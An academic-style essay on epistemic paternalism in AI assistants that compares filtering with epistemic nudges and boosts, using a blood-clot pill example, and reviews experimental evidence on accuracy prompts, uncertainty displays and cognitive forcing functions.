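# Epistemic nudges and boosts as alternatives to paternalistic filtering by AI assistants

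## What epistemic paternalism is and why people object to filtering

Epistemic paternalism is the practice of interfering with a person's inquiry, without consulting them, in order to improve what they believe or know. It is related to ordinary paternalism, which limits people's freedom for the sake of their welfare, as seat-belt laws do. The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in a 1991 paper on the control of communication in law and society, and philosophers have since discussed it mostly with examples from courtrooms, classrooms and clinics. AI assistants are a newer case. An assistant leaves nearly everything out of any answer, and its developers can decide what to leave out based on how it will affect users' beliefs.

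Developers filter when they withhold, remove or block information so that the user never weighs it. Epistemic nudges and boosts are gentler ways to pursue the same end. A nudge changes how or when information appears without removing any of it, while a boost strengthens a skill that the user can then apply as they wish. Both have defenders who propose them as replacements for filtering, but it is unclear whether they escape the objections to filtering or only make the same faults harder to see.

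### The definition

Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) developed Goldman's idea into a book-length defence, *Epistemic Paternalism*. On this account, an act is epistemically paternalistic if and only if it meets three conditions, which Croce restates in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*. One party interferes with another's freedom to conduct an inquiry as they see fit, does so without consulting them on whether to interfere, and aims to make them epistemically better off. For Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij, being epistemically better off means having more true beliefs and fewer false ones.

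A judge who keeps a defendant's criminal record from the jury meets all three conditions for epistemic paternalism. The jurors cannot weigh the record, nobody asks whether they want to see it, and the judge withholds it because it would probably mislead them. *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* (Pritchard, 2013) quotes a passage in which Goldman compares such rules of evidence to parents keeping dangerous toys away from children.

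The improvement condition concerns the aim of filtering, not its result, so a filter that leaves its users worse informed is still paternalistic, though probably unjustified. Filtering is also paternalistic when the user would gladly have agreed to it but was never asked. In *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, Jackson finds the condition about consultation too weak, since a person could ask, hear a refusal and go ahead anyway. Jackson would replace it with a condition about consent.

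Jackson also requires that the interference be intentional, which matters a lot for AI assistants because every summary omits something. An assistant is being paternalistic if it drops a figure because its developers expect readers to misunderstand it, but not if it drops the same figure to save space. The intention can be the developers', so the requirement can be applied without settling whether a language model can intend anything.

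Withholding information is only one form of interference. Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, lists three others: telling people what they would rather not know, deceiving them, and coercing them. Jackson adds controlling the order in which someone receives evidence and influencing how they weigh it.

Ahlstrom-Vij's defence of epistemic paternalism starts from overconfidence. People are prone to bias and also overrate their own reasoning, so they see why others should use reasoning aids but not why they should use them themselves. Help that people are free to decline will therefore miss many of those who need it. Ahlstrom-Vij does not conclude that every interference is justified. On the account that Croce reports, an interference is justified if the evidence suggests that everyone affected is highly likely to benefit, compared with the alternatives, and no moral or practical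 reason counts against interfering.

### One question and four responses

In the mid-1990s, a report in Britain that new contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots caused a panic, and many women stopped taking the pills. *Just a Numbers Game?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, gives an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. The risk did double, from 1 woman in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. The relative increase was 100 per cent, and the absolute increase was about 0.014 percentage points. Someone who hears only that the risk doubled cannot work out the absolute increase.

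Suppose a user shows an AI assistant a post saying that a pill doubles the risk of blood clots, and asks about it. The true figures are the British ones, and the developers want the user to understand the danger accurately. They could have built the assistant to respond in any of four ways.

With a filter, the assistant replies that clots are rare on this pill, affecting about 2 women in 7,000, and does not mention the doubled risk. The reply is true, and the user is probably less frightened, and rightly so. But the user does not learn that the post was correct and may well conclude that somebody made it up.

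A reply that uses a nudge starts with the fact that 6,998 of every 7,000 women who take the pill have no clot. It includes the doubling of the risk and the older figure further down, so it leaves out no evidence.

With a boost, the assistant teaches the user to ask for the absolute risks, meaning how many people out of how many are affected with the pill and how many without the change that the post is about. The user can ask that question about this post and later ones.

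A plain answer gives both figures together and stops there. The risk doubles, from 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000.

The filter withholds a truth, which is harder to defend than removing a lie. Joly Chock and Matheson illustrate the difference with two kinds of legal rule in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*. It is easy to see how laws against false advertising could help, since they keep falsehoods from an audience, but rules of evidence keep truths from jurors, which helps only if the jurors would have drawn false conclusions from them. Defending the filtered reply requires the same assumption about the person asking. The British panic is some evidence that the assumption holds for the public, but little evidence that it holds for that particular person.

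### Five objections to filtering

Filtering restricts free inquiry, because people cannot follow up evidence that never reaches them. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, imagines a library visitor who wants to read about the Vietnam War, and a well-read stranger who hides the one unreliable book on the shelf. The visitor may lose out from this apparent favour, because their interest may shift as they read, perhaps to war photography or the culture of wartime Saigon, and the bad book might have been a good place to start on those subjects. Similarly, the pill user may begin by asking whether the post is true and go on to ask whether the older pill would suit them better. To answer that, they would need the comparison between 1 and 2 in 7,000, which the filter has removed.

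An omission also does more harm when an assistant makes it than when a single web page does. *Position* (2026) contrasts search engines, which show a ranked list of competing sources, with conversational systems, which combine searching, filtering and explaining into one fluent answer. A search user who misses the doubling on one page may find it on the next. Defenders of epistemic paternalism reply that it is meant to make informed belief easier, so inquiry gains more than it loses. That reply is fair when the question is fixed in advance, as in a trial, where Simpson accepts paternalism, but a conversation with an assistant rarely has a fixed question.

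The objection from consent applies even if the filter does no harm. It rests on people's claim over whether others interfere with them at all, which Bullock calls personal sovereignty. If somebody played physics lectures to you while you slept and you woke up knowing some quantum mechanics, Bullock thinks you could rightly complain, even if you had wanted to learn the subject. Bullock also doubts that better beliefs alone could outweigh this claim. The pill user asked about a doubling, and someone removed it from the reply without any sign, so the user had no chance to refuse.

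Bernal and Axtell (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, a collection that shares its title with Ahlstrom-Vij's book, observe that people who accept a role such as juror agree to go without certain information. Users could agree to a filter too. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes future AI agents acting as "attention guardians" that screen out clickbait and irrelevant advertisements, and a user who switches on such a guardian, knowing what it does, has consented. Developers could therefore ask users before filtering. But Ahlstrom-Vij's case for paternalism rests on people not seeing their own need for help, so a developer who finds that case convincing has a reason not to ask.

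A filter also relies on its designer's fallible judgment. It improves beliefs only if the designer is right about the facts and about how this user would take them, which is much harder to know. Consider a user with an inherited condition whose risk of a clot on the older pill is already 1 in 100. If the new pill doubles that risk, it adds 1 case in 100, which is seventy times the increase the developers had in mind. The alarming ratio is useful to this user because the reassuring figure of 2 in 7,000 is wrong for them. Ahlstrom-Vij's own standard, that everyone affected is highly likely to benefit, looks hard to meet with a filter that treats all users alike.

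More medical knowledge would not by itself solve this. Croce argues that expertise in a subject is not enough to qualify someone to interfere. His example is an eminent mathematician who blurts out the solution to a problem that a student was supposed to work through alone. The mathematician knows the subject but misjudges what the student needs. With AI systems, such errors are also harder to notice. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) notes that a human expert's fallibility is comparatively easy to detect, and describes AI systems as showing no hesitation or self-doubt that might put a user on guard. A mistaken filter also removes some of the evidence that would have exposed the mistake. Simpson raises the possibility of dishonest judges as well, because once a system for controlling information exists, people with worse motives will want to run it. A manufacturer, for example, would have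 its own reasons for preferring that nobody mention the doubling.

People also object that filtering is disrespectful. Filtering evidence for someone's own good means acting on a low estimate of their ability to handle it. Pritchard makes this point about the courtroom in *Law*, where he says the legal system controls what jurors see because it does not trust them to evaluate it correctly. Fox (2019) holds that care and concern can make a paternalist less blameworthy, but still sets out to explain why people feel insulted by benevolent paternalism. In the pill case the estimate is very low, since the user would only have to compare 1 in 7,000 with 2 in 7,000.

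A developer might answer that many people do misread relative risks, and that acting on this fact insults no one. But the fact is about people in general, and the filtered reply also goes to statisticians and nurses. How far the objection applies is disputed. In *Adding Insult to Injury*, Bishop (2024) asks whether censorship is insulting at all, and one of the examples is a government that restricts misleading anti-vaccination propaganda to get more parents to vaccinate their children. Filtering the claim about the pill is harder to justify than that restriction, because the claim is accurate.

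The last objection is that filtering makes people dependent, because those whose evidence is sorted for them get no practice in sorting it. Fratantonio grants that strong paternalistic measures may produce true beliefs and even knowledge, but expects them to fail at making anyone a better epistemic agent, meaning someone disposed to handle evidence well. Bernal and Axtell report a stronger objection, that epistemic paternalism helps create the incompetence it is supposed to correct. If the pill user sees another post a week later saying that a different medicine triples the risk of a stroke, they will be no better prepared to assess it than they were the first, and will probably ask the assistant again.

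How much this matters depends on what counts as being epistemically better off. If only true belief counts, relying on a dependable assistant harms the user only when the assistant fails or is unavailable. Pritchard rejects this narrow measure and thinks paternalists should also consider the value of other epistemic standings, such as understanding. By that wider measure, a filter can work perfectly and still fall short of its aim, because the user ends up with a correct opinion about one pill but doesn't understand why the post was both accurate and misleading.

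### Answering an objection and hiding it

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies how people reason about risk, and his team trace the public's trouble with health statistics to two causes, which the Association for Psychological Science describes as confusing presentation and a lack of statistical skill. A nudge changes the presentation and a boost builds the skill. Neither has to keep anything from the user, which is why people propose them as milder than a filter. But a nudge or boost answers an objection to filtering only if it lacks the feature objected to. If the feature is still there and users are just less likely to notice it, the objection is hidden. The nudged reply about the pill, for example, could still restrict inquiry. If users read past the 6,998 in 7,000 to the doubled risk and draw their own conclusions, their inquiry is as free as it would have been with the plain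 answer. If nearly all of them stop at the first line, and the developers counted on that, the doubled risk has no effect on what they conclude, yet they have less to complain about because it is on the screen. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) warns of this kind of outcome on a large scale, with nudging by AI systems that can "invisibly shape the collective mind". Similarly, a boost that teaches users to ask for absolute risks answers the objection about dependence if they can then assess the next post alone, but hides it if they have only learned to bring every post back to the assistant.

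## What counts as an epistemic nudge

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" in their 2008 book of that name. They defined a nudge as any aspect of choice architecture, the setting in which people choose, that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. They added that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid. A cafeteria manager who puts the salads at eye level and the brownies on a higher shelf is nudging, because more people will take salad and anyone who wants a brownie can still have one. Taking brownies off the menu would not be a nudge, because it removes an option.

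Thaler and Sunstein recommended nudges as a means of libertarian paternalism, the policy of steering people toward what is good for them while leaving every option open. But people can nudge without being benevolent, as a shop does when it plays Christmas music to sell more. People can also nudge beliefs. *Nudging for Better Beliefs*, by the philosophers Piedrahita and Vermaire, gives the example of a doctor who can tell a patient either that 90 of 100 people are alive five years after an operation or that 10 of 100 are dead. Both statements are true and report the same result, but a patient who hears about the survivors is more likely to think the operation is safe.

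Philosophers call a nudge that influences belief a doxastic nudge, from the Greek word for belief. The belief can be true or false. A doxastic nudge is epistemic if its designer aims at true belief and neither removes evidence nor forces belief. Some philosophers apply a stricter standard, reserving the term "epistemic nudge" for nudges that result in knowledge or justified belief.

### Why the definition does not carry over to belief

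Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, tightened Thaler and Sunstein's idea of a nudge into four conditions. A nudges B when A makes it more likely that B will do something, does so mainly by triggering B's shallow cognitive processes, leaves B's options intact, and leaves B able to resist easily. Shallow processes are fast, take little effort and stop short of full deliberation. To resist easily, B must be able to notice the pressure and hold back, and the situation must not seriously weaken those abilities, for example through time pressure or distraction. Saghai's example of failing this last condition is a television advert for a medicine, in which a monotonous voice reads out the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. Viewers can resist the advert, but not easily, so Saghai calls it a prod instead of a nudge.

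Piedrahita and Vermaire (2025), in *Nudging for Judging that p*, give two reasons why a doxastic nudge can't be defined by simply replacing "do something" with "believe something" in Saghai's definition. First, the resulting definition covers too much. A cafeteria customer nudged into taking the vegetarian dish will then believe they have taken it, but this is an ordinary belief based on seeing what is on their tray. Second, the conditions about options and resistance suggest that people choose their beliefs, which most philosophers deny. Someone shown overwhelming evidence that a pill doubles the risk of blood clots may be unable to resist the conclusion, but nobody has coerced them.

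Saghai concludes that an influence is not a nudge if it creates a belief where the person had none, because someone with no prior opinion has no wish to resist and the test of easy resistance cannot apply to them. People often ask assistants about things on which they have no opinion yet, so if Saghai's conditions applied unchanged, much of what looks like nudging by assistants would not count.

Dropping the two conditions about choice does not help either. Without them, a doxastic nudge would be anything that encourages a belief by triggering the shallow processes that directly produce it. Piedrahita and Vermaire test this definition on a case they call Obvious Phone. While talking to a friend, you take out the new iPhone and hold it at eye level. Your friend immediately believes, without reflection, that you have the new iPhone. By this definition you have nudged your friend, though you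 only showed them the evidence. A useful definition has to exclude this case but still include the doctor's choice of words.

### Three accounts of nudging belief

Grundmann's *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging* keeps the shallow processes but replaces the conditions about choice. A nudges B toward a belief when A intentionally makes the belief more likely by triggering B's shallow processes, while preserving both the facts that B represents and B's rational control over the belief. B has rational control if B can still revise the belief in light of further evidence, which brainwashing would prevent. Grundmann's examples include making a claim salient, presenting it as a default assumption, and mentioning a number that will pull people's estimates toward it. The definition covers only what Grundmann calls brute nudges, which work entirely through automatic processes, so it excludes warnings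 and labels that get people to think.

Grundmann does not explain in detail what it takes to preserve the represented facts. If B must learn no new facts at all, the condition excludes the phone case, since your friend learns what is in your hand. But Piedrahita and Vermaire object that it would then exclude nearly every nudge. In their example, a politician's team hires a famous, well-liked actor instead of an unknown volunteer to read the lines in a campaign advert. This looks like a typical nudge, yet viewers learn the new fact that the actor appears in the advert.

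Grundmann's main example has the same problem. A court's public relations manager wants a political leader's loyal followers to accept that the leader is guilty of murder, so chooses unflattering pictures of the leader for the official reports. The followers learn at least that such pictures exist. A fact is relevant to a belief if it gives people some reason to hold or reject it. An obvious repair, requiring only that the relevant facts stay the same, would therefore add an appeal to reasons that Grundmann's definition does not contain.

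The philosopher Kengo Miyazono does build relevance into the definition. Miyazono separates the evidence available to someone from the context in which they judge it, meaning factors with no bearing on the truth, such as wording or position. An epistemic nudge changes the context. Miyazono calls a change to the evidence an epistemic incentive, although it need not motivate anybody. A health authority nudges if it announces that 999 in 1,000 vaccinated people have no severe side effects, rather than that 1 in 1,000 does. If it kept reports of rare side effects from the public, it would be changing the evidence. Many interventions change both, so Miyazono classifies them by their primary aim. The phone is therefore not a nudge, and the actor probably is, since the campaign uses the actor mainly for their appeal.

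Context and evidence are not always separable, however. When a health authority chooses the reassuring wording, people may infer that it recommends the vaccine, and its recommendation is evidence. Miyazono accepts that if wording worked entirely this way, choosing it would no longer be a nudge, but doubts that current research supports that strong a claim.

Piedrahita and Vermaire's own account, the Normative View, allows a nudge to change the evidence. A nudges B toward a belief when A makes B more likely to hold it by intervening in B's circumstances, B keeps rational control over the belief, and the intervention's rational force does not explain its effect. An intervention has rational force to the extent that it gives someone good reason for the belief. The phone has enough to explain why your friend is convinced. The actor has a little, because a respected person's willingness to read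 the lines is weak evidence that they are true. But the campaign hopes for a bigger effect than that evidence justifies, and relies on a comforting voice and the memory of the upright characters the actor has played to produce it. This gap between the advert's effect and the evidence it provides is what makes it a nudge.

This seems the best of the three accounts on these cases, and it does not depend on any disputed theory of fast and slow thinking. Its drawback is that classifying an intervention requires knowing how strongly it affects people and how strongly it ought to, and Piedrahita and Vermaire admit that particular cases will be open to debate. *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (Levy, 2019) argues that well-designed nudges present people with reasons. If people generally gave those reasons the weight they deserve, almost nothing would be a nudge on the Normative View. Piedrahita and Vermaire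 think this unlikely. If a default were only an implicit recommendation, it should work no better than an explicit one, but making people organ donors by default has increased enrolment more than official appeals have.

### Triggering, blocking and informing

The philosophers Adrien Barton and Till Grüne-Yanoff divide nudges by how they work. Some trigger a heuristic, a mental shortcut that relies on only a few cues. Others, such as a compulsory cooling-off period before a purchase, block a heuristic that would mislead people. Others simply inform people, like a sign warning that a river is dangerous to swim in. A shocking health warning on a cigarette packet both informs smokers and triggers a heuristic.

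An assistant could use any of these with the user who has read that a pill doubles the risk of clots. It could open its reply by saying that 6,998 women in 7,000 have no clot. This relies on a heuristic, because it works only if people give extra weight to reassuring wording or to what they read first. The assistant could instead ask the user to guess how many women in 7,000 get a clot before showing the answer, which could block the jump from "doubles" to "dangerous". Or it could inform the user by adding a note on where the figures come from.

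Whether informing people counts as nudging is disputed. *A Better Nudge Definition for Behavioral Public Policy* (Tor, 2026) defines nudges by their reliance on behavioural processes and excludes traditional disclosures of information. The Normative View also excludes information that people give the weight it deserves. Blocking a heuristic fits that view's definition of a nudge better. Piedrahita and Vermaire imagine someone who has good evidence but is about to be distracted by something irrelevant, and a well-wisher who removes the distraction. They call this an enabling nudge. The well-wisher is nudging because they supply no new reason, but the person now bases their belief on evidence they already had.

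### Features of an assistant

Philosophers developed these accounts with adverts, court reports and vaccine campaigns in mind, but they can also be applied to AI assistants. The table classifies six features of an assistant accordingly.

| Feature | Grundmann | Miyazono | Piedrahita and Vermaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source order | Nudge | Nudge, unless the order is itself evidence of quality | Nudge if position affects belief more than it should |
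| Short answer by default | Not a nudge, since the user takes in fewer facts | Nudge if the rest is easy to reach | Nudge on reading, not directly on belief |
| Confirmation step | Outside the definition, since it prompts deliberation | Nudge | Nudge, probably an enabling one |
| Bolded caveats | Nudge | Nudge | Nudge, unless the bold type gives reason enough for its effect |
| Confident or hedged wording | Nudge if only the tone differs | Nudge if only the tone differs | Nudge if only the tone differs |
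| "Disputed" tag | Not a nudge | Not a nudge | Nudge only if users overreact to it |

Order is a familiar example of nudging. Parmer (2022), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, regards ordering strategies as plausibly a form of nudging and discusses the order of names on a ballot. But if an assistant lists five sources on the pill and puts the drug regulator first, users may reasonably take the top place as a recommendation. A thought experiment in Grundmann's (2021) reply to critics suggests how to check whether they are responding to one. If shoppers knew that a supermarket had distributed its products at random, they would have no reason to take a place on the eye-level shelf as a recommendation, yet Grundmann expects that they would still slightly favour that shelf because it is easier to reach. Developers could similarly tell some users that the list of sources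 is in random order. Any remaining preference for the top source would not be a response to a recommendation, so the order would be a nudge on all three accounts.

When an assistant gives a short answer by default, with the rest one click away, it first affects what people read. Piedrahita and Vermaire distinguish nudges on belief from nudges that affect behaviour directly, and they put most defaults in the second group. The short answer encourages the user to stop after three sentences, and the user's resulting belief may be a reasonable response to those sentences, just as the cafeteria customer reasonably believes that they took the vegetarian dish. An assistant can therefore influence beliefs a great deal through a default without nudging any belief in the Normative View's sense.

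The accounts also disagree about whether a confirmation step is a nudge. Suppose the user asks for a message warning friends against the pill, and the assistant first asks whether they have looked at the absolute risks. On Miyazono's account this question is a nudge, because it contains no new figures and its timing is part of the context. On the Normative View it is an enabling nudge if it leads the user to make better use of figures they have already seen. Grundmann's definition excludes the question because it works by making people think. Bolding a caveat is more clearly a nudge, since it changes none of the answer's words and Grundmann lists salience among the means of nudging belief.

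Whether an assistant's wording counts as a nudge depends partly on whether the assistant means what its tone implies. An assistant that writes "clots are probably rare" because the studies are weak is reporting how good the evidence is, and a user who becomes less sure is responding to a reason. If the developers make it sound certain because certainty persuades, they deceive users about the evidence, and Saghai excludes deception from nudging. In one of Saghai's cases, an investigator gives research participants a false memory of having loved asparagus as children, and they come to want it more. The participants still have all their options, but Saghai calls this a prod because they cannot easily resist an influence they have no reason to suspect. A warm or fluent style that implies nothing about the evidence is more like the actor's voice, and all three accounts can treat it as a nudge.

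The "disputed" tag comes from a proposal for labelling problematic posts on Facebook. Miyazono classes it as a change in evidence, not a nudge, because its primary aim is to tell readers something about how reliable the post is. Like a typical nudge, the tag leaves the post up for anyone to read, so an intervention can leave inquiry free without being a nudge. On the Normative View, whether the tag is a nudge depends on how readers react. The post about the pill is accurate, though alarming. If a reader decided from the tag alone that the doubling was invented, they would be going well beyond what one word can support, and the tag would be a nudge toward a false belief, whatever its designers intended.

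### Nudges, filters and buried information

Filtering is not nudging on any of the three accounts. The filtered reply about the pill leaves out the doubled risk, and so changes both the facts the user represents and the evidence available to them. The user then draws a sensible conclusion from incomplete evidence, so the reply works through reasons and the Normative View excludes it too.

Whether a filter removes evidence, though, depends on what its reply is compared with. For an assistant, a good comparison is the plain answer it would have given if nobody had wanted to steer the user's beliefs. The filtered reply leaves out a fact that both the plain answer and the nudged reply include. Saghai instead compares a person's options with those they had before the influence. That comparison works less well here, because the pill user had only the post before asking, so even the filtered reply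 takes nothing away and adds a true figure.

This distinction is much less clear when a fact is present but few people read it. Suppose 1,000 users ask about the post, the assistant mentions the doubling in the twelfth paragraph of its reply, and only 3 users read that far. The other 997 never weigh the doubling, just as if the assistant had filtered it out. The requirement of rational control does not rule out this case, because all 997 could still revise their belief if they saw the fact.

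Miyazono considers a similar case, in which a search engine ranks some information so low that it is very hard to find, and argues that this is not a nudge, because Thaler and Sunstein require nudges to be easy to avoid. A cafeteria that hid its brownies would fail the same condition. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* raises a related complaint, that nudged people recover their full choice only by taking the time to consider a form.

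But effort alone does not settle the case of the twelfth paragraph. Scrolling down takes a few seconds, and users don't do it because they don't know there is anything to find. Saghai's test of easy resistance works better here because it covers whether people can notice an influence as well as whether they can resist it. For policies that affect whole groups, Saghai applies the test to the average person, so three unusually thorough readers would not be enough to pass it. If the reply opened with the 6,998 women and added that the post's claim was accurate and explained below, users who cared about the claim could easily find the explanation, and those who stopped reading would know what they were skipping.

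The developers' reason for the placement also matters, because on Jackson's account epistemic paternalism has to be intentional. If they put the doubling in the twelfth paragraph because they expected nobody to get there, they have interfered with the user's inquiry much as they would have by deleting it. A reply that is just long and badly organised is not paternalistic. But if the developers see from their logs that only 3 users in 1,000 reach the paragraph and they leave it where it is, they can no longer blame its placement on bad organisation.

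## How well defaults, friction and salience improve judgment

Epistemic nudges are meant to help users form true beliefs, but only experiments can show whether they do. Most of these experiments test one of three devices. Salience draws attention to a piece of information, friction adds a small step or delay, and a default determines what people get if they do nothing. Researchers have tested salience on millions of social media users, and friction mostly in online experiments with a few hundred people each. There is little direct evidence about defaults in AI assistants.

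### Belief, discernment, sharing and reliance

These experiments measure different outcomes, and it is easy to mistake success on one for success on another. Suppose a user rates a true post about a pill as 70 per cent likely to be true and a false post as 50 per cent likely. The ratings measure belief, and the 20-point gap between them measures discernment. If a warning lowers the ratings to 60 and 40 per cent, the user believes the false post less but is no better at telling it from the true one.

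*AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* points out that people may correctly judge a headline to be false and share it anyway, so sharing is a separate outcome from judgment. A prompt could therefore stop a user from forwarding a false post without changing what they think of it.

Researchers who study AI assistants usually measure reliance. Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. A user who ignored everything the assistant wrote would never over-rely on it, but would get no help from it either.

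### Salience: reminders about accuracy

Salience matters because people weigh only a few considerations at a time, and those that stand out are more likely to be among them. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand applied this idea to misinformation. In their early experiments, people were much more likely to call a headline accurate if it was true, but its truth had little effect on whether they would share it. Most also said it was important to share only accurate news. Pennycook and Rand inferred that social media distracts people from a goal they already have, so a reminder of that goal should help.

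In the usual experiment, participants first judge the accuracy of one unrelated headline, then say how likely they would be to share each of a series of true and false headlines. Roozenbeek et al. (2021) quote an early result with COVID-19 headlines, in which this accuracy reminder "nearly tripled" discernment between true and false headlines in what people intended to share. Their own replication found no effect among the first 701 participants, and a small one appeared only after they had recruited 882 more.

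Pennycook and Rand later pooled 20 of their own experiments on such prompts, with 26,863 participants in total. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) cites this analysis in its review. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average intention to share was 0.341 for false headlines and 0.396 for true ones. After a prompt, the averages were 0.309 and 0.404. Intention to share false headlines fell by about 10 per cent, while the change for true headlines was too small to distinguish from chance. Discernment, the gap between the two averages, rose by 72 per cent, but that figure alone would mislead most readers. The gap was so small to begin with that the rise was only about 0.04 on the scale.

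The effect is fairly consistent across groups. *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* tested prompts on 34,286 people, and sharing of false claims fell by 9.4 per cent. Researchers who disagreed about whether prompts work on American conservatives settled part of the dispute by analysing 21 experiments together. Their paper, *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, reports that prompts improved sharing discernment among Republicans and conservatives in all 70 statistical models, although the size of the effect depended on party for the single-headline version of the prompt.

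In all these experiments, people only said what they would share. Lin, Pennycook and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, measured what people actually shared. They randomly assigned 33 million Facebook users to see either ordinary adverts or a few that encouraged them to think about accuracy. Among users who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial, those shown the accuracy adverts were 2.6 per cent less likely than the control group to share any within an hour of seeing the first one. The other 93.5 per cent of the sample, who had shared none that week, showed no effect.

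On Twitter, the team showed about three such adverts a day, for at least eight days, to people who had recently shared low-quality content. Sharing of low-quality content fell by 3.7 per cent among everyone assigned to the campaign, and by an estimated 6.3 per cent among those who saw at least one advert. Their other posts did not fall significantly, so the adverts did not simply make people post less.

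It is less clear that reminders help people judge what is true. *Combating misinformation* compared nine interventions on 33,233 Americans and found that a wide variety of them could improve discernment, both in judging accuracy and in deciding what to share. But the nine included digital literacy tips and debunking, which give people more information than a reminder does. In an experiment reported in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an accuracy prompt alone did not significantly improve discernment in belief.

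An accuracy reminder helps only someone who has lost sight of accuracy and could recognise a falsehood if they thought about it. A user who asks an AI assistant whether a post about a pill is true is already thinking about accuracy, and asks because they can't tell. The reminder might do more good later, if the same user wants help writing a message to warn their friends.

### Salience: uncertainty in the assistant's answer

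An assistant can also point out which parts of its answer it is unsure about, in the hope that users will check those parts and rely on the rest. *U-Lens* (2026) summarises earlier findings that wording that expresses uncertainty can change users' trust, confidence, performance and how often they agree with a model. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes research in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective.

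Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw one uncertainty score per answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw the model's less certain words highlighted in red. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

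None of the displays made people more accurate. The group with plain answers got 65.7 per cent of the questions right, and the other groups got between 61.7 and 64.8 per cent, differences that could easily be due to chance. Highlighting words made people agree with the model more often, in 73.0 per cent of cases instead of 67.4. Perhaps they assumed the words without highlighting were reliable. But the highlighting showed the model's confidence in each word, which is different from its confidence in the facts. A model might split its probability between "rare" and "uncommon", either of which would be fine, and then give the wrong number of blood clots with high confidence.

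The diagram had a different side effect. People who saw it opened links in about 32 per cent of cases, compared with 56 per cent with plain answers, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess reliability without leaving the page. If so, people partly relied on the model's assessment of itself in place of the checking that the diagram was meant to encourage. Even a display that adds information and hides nothing can therefore lead people to examine less evidence.

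Measuring reliance properly requires knowing what people would have answered on their own. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 participants answer each question before and after seeing a language model's advice, which was sometimes wrong. The questions included logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. When a participant's first answer differed from the advice, Bo and colleagues measured how often people followed good advice and how often they resisted bad advice. They also divided the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. A higher ratio is better, and someone who could not tell good advice from bad would score 1.

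| Form of advice on the logic puzzles | Followed good advice | Resisted bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The disclaimer, one sentence reminding people to verify the information, was the only intervention that significantly improved the ratio, though not when participants had to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Highlighting helped people resist bad advice, but they also seemed to follow less of the good advice. With highlighting, their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the model than after right ones. No intervention made people's final answers more accurate on either task.

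### Friction

Friction, such as a delay or a question, is meant to give people time to notice problems in a fluent answer that they would otherwise tend to accept at once. On social media, the simplest version is a pause. *How can we combat online misinformation?* reports that when the psychologist Lisa Fazio had people stop for a few seconds to consider whether a post was accurate, their sharing intentions changed in much the same way as after an accuracy prompt. The review also gives the example of Twitter suggesting that users read an article before retweeting it.

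Asking for more effort can have a larger effect, but it also makes people share fewer true things. In *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* (2021), participants who had to give reasons for their view of a headline's accuracy shared 27 per cent fewer false headlines and 14 per cent fewer true ones. This improved discernment, but if the same percentages applied on a platform where people would otherwise share 900 true posts and 100 false ones, they would share 126 fewer true posts and 27 fewer false ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false post does.

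Researchers studying AI-assisted decisions borrowed the cognitive forcing function from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt experts who might otherwise act on a first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions in a nutrition task. Participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or ask to see it. When the AI was wrong, people in these groups answered correctly about carbohydrates 27 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for people who saw a suggestion with an explanation, according to a summary of the experiment. The difference is large, but most answers in these cases were still wrong even with the forcing functions.

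Tests with language models have given less encouraging results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people received five writing tasks. Each task came with a plan and a draft produced by a model, and in three of them the researchers had planted an error. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to work out what would happen if one of its steps changed, a third had to do both, and a control group did neither.

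People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, significantly fewer than people who considered changes to the plan. But they did not differ significantly from the control group, which is the comparison that matters when deciding whether to add friction. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, people who had identified assumptions had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than people who had faced no friction. Participants rated the exercise about changing the plan as more helpful, although it had the highest rate of over-reliance, so a developer who relied on user ratings would have chosen the worse design.

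Bo and colleagues tested friction by leaving out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the model's reasoning. On the logic puzzles, this helped people resist bad advice, as the table shows. With the jar of beans, it mostly made them ignore the model. If any movement toward the model's estimate counts as reliance, people resisted 43 per cent of bad advice instead of 15 per cent, but followed 67 per cent of good advice instead of 91 per cent. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken over their first answer.

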